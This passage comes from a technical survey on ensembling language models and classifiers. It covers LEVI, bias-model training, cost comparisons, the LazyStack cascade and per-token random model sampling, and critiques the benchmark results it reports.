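The LEVI experiments used a T5 model with 60 million weights to predict ratings from one to five. For films, the training data covered five popular genres and the test data covered 12 others. For Amazon products, the training data were early ratings of books and the test data were ratings of seven other kinds of product. The figures are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

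| Method | New film genres | New kinds of product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 1.268 | 2.029 |
| WiSE-FT | 1.253 | 2.515 |
| Average of fine-tuned T5 and T5 with only its last layer tuned | 1.127 | 1.752 |
| Average of fine-tuned T5 and T5 trained from scratch | 1.159 | 1.521 |
| LEVI | 1.065 | 1.298 |

Both two-model ensembles beat WiSE-FT here, and LEVI beat both ensembles with little more computation than one T5. But the fine-tuned T5 baseline is very weak. Its error on new products is above 2.0, and always predicting a rating of three would do better, because that prediction is never wrong by more than two. The inputs are also unlike ordinary text. They consist of details such as user numbers and product titles, without the reviews, and pretraining gives a language model no information about what a particular user number means.

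Most of the gain on such inputs may come from the small network. On its own, it had an error of 1.158 on the new film genres, much lower than fine-tuned T5's. On book ratings from a later year, its error was 1.326, compared with 1.543 for fine-tuned T5 and 1.310 for LEVI. Combining T5's layers without the small network gave the lowest error on those ratings, 1.285.

The most relevant test for text classifiers was predicting sentiment from the text of Amazon reviews. LEVI's error was 0.587 in distribution and 0.691 out of distribution, compared with 0.686 and 0.802 for fine-tuned T5. The better two-model ensemble from the ratings tests had errors of 0.624 and 0.727. LEVI's error was lower than fine-tuned T5's by 0.099 in distribution and 0.111 out of distribution, so much of its out-of-distribution gain may come from being a better model overall.

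### Training against known biases

Another method uses a second model only during training. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) first train a "bias model" on examples where a known shortcut works. They then train the main model with the two sets of probabilities multiplied together:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

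where p comes from the main model and b from the bias model.

Suppose a hypothesis shares all its words with the premise, and the bias model gives "follows" a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. The loss is then 0.11 if "follows" is correct and 3.00 if another label is, so the main model learns mostly from examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails. After training, Zhao and colleagues use only the main model.

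With several bias models, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 63.1% to 70.6%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.5%. On a fact-checking test designed to defeat shortcuts, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 69.1%. But accuracy on the ordinary fact-checking data also rose, from 86.1% to 93.3%. Discouraging a model from using cues that work on familiar data should not normally improve its accuracy on that data, so something else may have contributed to both fact-checking gains.

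The method only works against shortcuts that someone has already identified. Zhao and colleagues also found that training against a shortcut that doesn't occur in the test data can lower accuracy. This sometimes happened on HANS, which has no examples of negation-word bias, when they added a bias model for negation words. When the kind of shift is unknown, an ensemble at least doesn't require its builder to guess which cues will fail.

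### What an ensemble costs

The table compares these approaches, counting one fine-tuning run, one stored model and one pass through the network as one unit each. M is the number of members, all the same size, and K is the number of folds used for stacking.

| Approach | Training | Storage | Running, per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of full models | M | M | M |
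| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | M | 1 and M small adapters | M |
| Ensemble with stacking | K × M | M and the aggregator | M |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LEVI with T5 | About 1 or less | About 1.03 | About 1 |
| One model trained to imitate an ensemble | M + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each training run also takes less compute with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Stacking five members with five folds takes 30 runs, but most of them leave out one fold, so together they use about as much compute as 25 runs on all the data. The last row doesn't include the compute the ensemble uses to label the training examples.

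Running a classifier in regular use soon takes more computation than everything else. Removing members from an ensemble reduces both the waiting time and the total computation, while running them on separate machines reduces only the waiting time. In the *CORE-STACK+* study, Mohammad cut a stack of 14 image models to six, which raised its speed from 312 to 528 images per second. Memory use fell from 28.4 to 17.9 GB, and accuracy improved by 1.5%. The smaller stack was as fast as the best single model because most of the removed models were large. The aggregator added almost no computation.

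### Running members only when needed

Many inputs are easy enough for one or two members. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) exploits this by stopping when the members that have run so far agree. LazyStack, which Colaço, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) present in *Unifying Stacking and Cascading for Efficient Ensemble Inference*, instead learns both the order of the members and how to combine them:

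1. Using labelled validation examples, it learns which member to run next. The choice depends on which members have already run, the latest answer and how uncertain that answer was. The procedure rewards correct answers and charges for each member's running time.
2. It keeps the most common sequences. In the tests, three to eight of them covered at least 95% of inputs.
3. It trains a small aggregator for every stage of these sequences. If the order is B, E, A, it needs one for B, one for B and E, and one for all three. This usually takes 12 to 18 aggregators, whereas a pool of eight members has 255 possible combinations.
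4. For a new input, it runs the members in order, combines their probabilities after each one, and stops once the combined confidence passes a threshold.

The member that needs the least compute isn't always the best one to start with. In one illustration with image models, starting with that member means running four models and taking 70.6 milliseconds to reach a confident answer. Starting with a slower but more confident model means running two models and taking 36.4 milliseconds.

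On AG News, a set of news topics, LazyStack scored 95.3% against the full stack's 95.8% and was 4.5 times as fast. On SST-5, it scored 87.4% against 89.2% and was 3.8 times as fast. These SST-5 scores are much higher than the 53% that Cetinkaya and colleagues' prompted models reached on five levels of sentiment, so the two tests probably aren't comparable. LazyStack was 2.6 times as fast on MMLU and 3.2 times as fast on a set of school science questions, but these speedups are relative to always using a model of about 70 billion weights, not to the full ensemble.

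None of these text results isolates the effect of a distribution shift, and such a shift could make the stopping rule fail. Colaço and colleagues set the threshold on validation data so that LazyStack keeps about 97% of the full ensemble's accuracy. If the first members become overconfident on new data, LazyStack will stop before reaching a member that could have corrected them. If the first member were as overconfident as Shen and colleagues' detector of AI-written text, LazyStack would often stop after that member and give the wrong answer. Stopping when members agree can fail in a similar way if they rely on the same shortcut.

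A user could check for this by running the full ensemble on a random sample of new inputs. If the ensemble's answers differ from LazyStack's much more often than they did on the validation data, the threshold no longer suits the new inputs.

### Sampling from one model at a time

In text generation, an ensemble can instead save time by picking one model at random for each token and drawing from its probabilities. This is equivalent to drawing from the ensemble's average, or from a weighted average if each model's chance of being picked equals its weight. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* measured how much time this saves.

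A model that hasn't generated a token recently must first process the tokens the others have written. It can do this in a single pass, which takes little longer than a pass for one token because reading the model's weights from memory takes most of the time. However, all the models have to stay loaded.

| Tokens per second | Two Qwen models | Three models with different designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
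| Single model | 63.7 | 54.4 |
| Averaging, one model after another | 32.7 | 17.2 |
| Averaging, models in parallel | 34.6 | 31.6 |
| One random model per token | 58.3 | 46.2 |

Running the models in parallel helps less than one might expect, because they have to exchange probabilities after every token.

*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* also found that random picking was about as accurate as ordinary averaging. On school mathematics problems, the two Qwen models scored 83.0% with random picking and 83.1% with averaging, compared with 79.8% for the better model alone. On MMLU, they scored 65.6% and 66.1%, both below the better model's 66.8%. These figures use the best weights from a search in steps of 0.1, which probably favours the ensembles slightly. The tests used general chat models without a distribution shift, so they support the claim of equal quality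 but provide little evidence about robustness.

The method doesn't replace averaging when a classifier has to return the most probable label, because finding that label requires the averaged probabilities and therefore a pass through every member. Repeating the random draw can take more passes and still give the wrong label. If a single draw is right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example with three models, the majority of 15 draws is right only about 79% of the time, whereas three passes are enough to calculate the average exactly.
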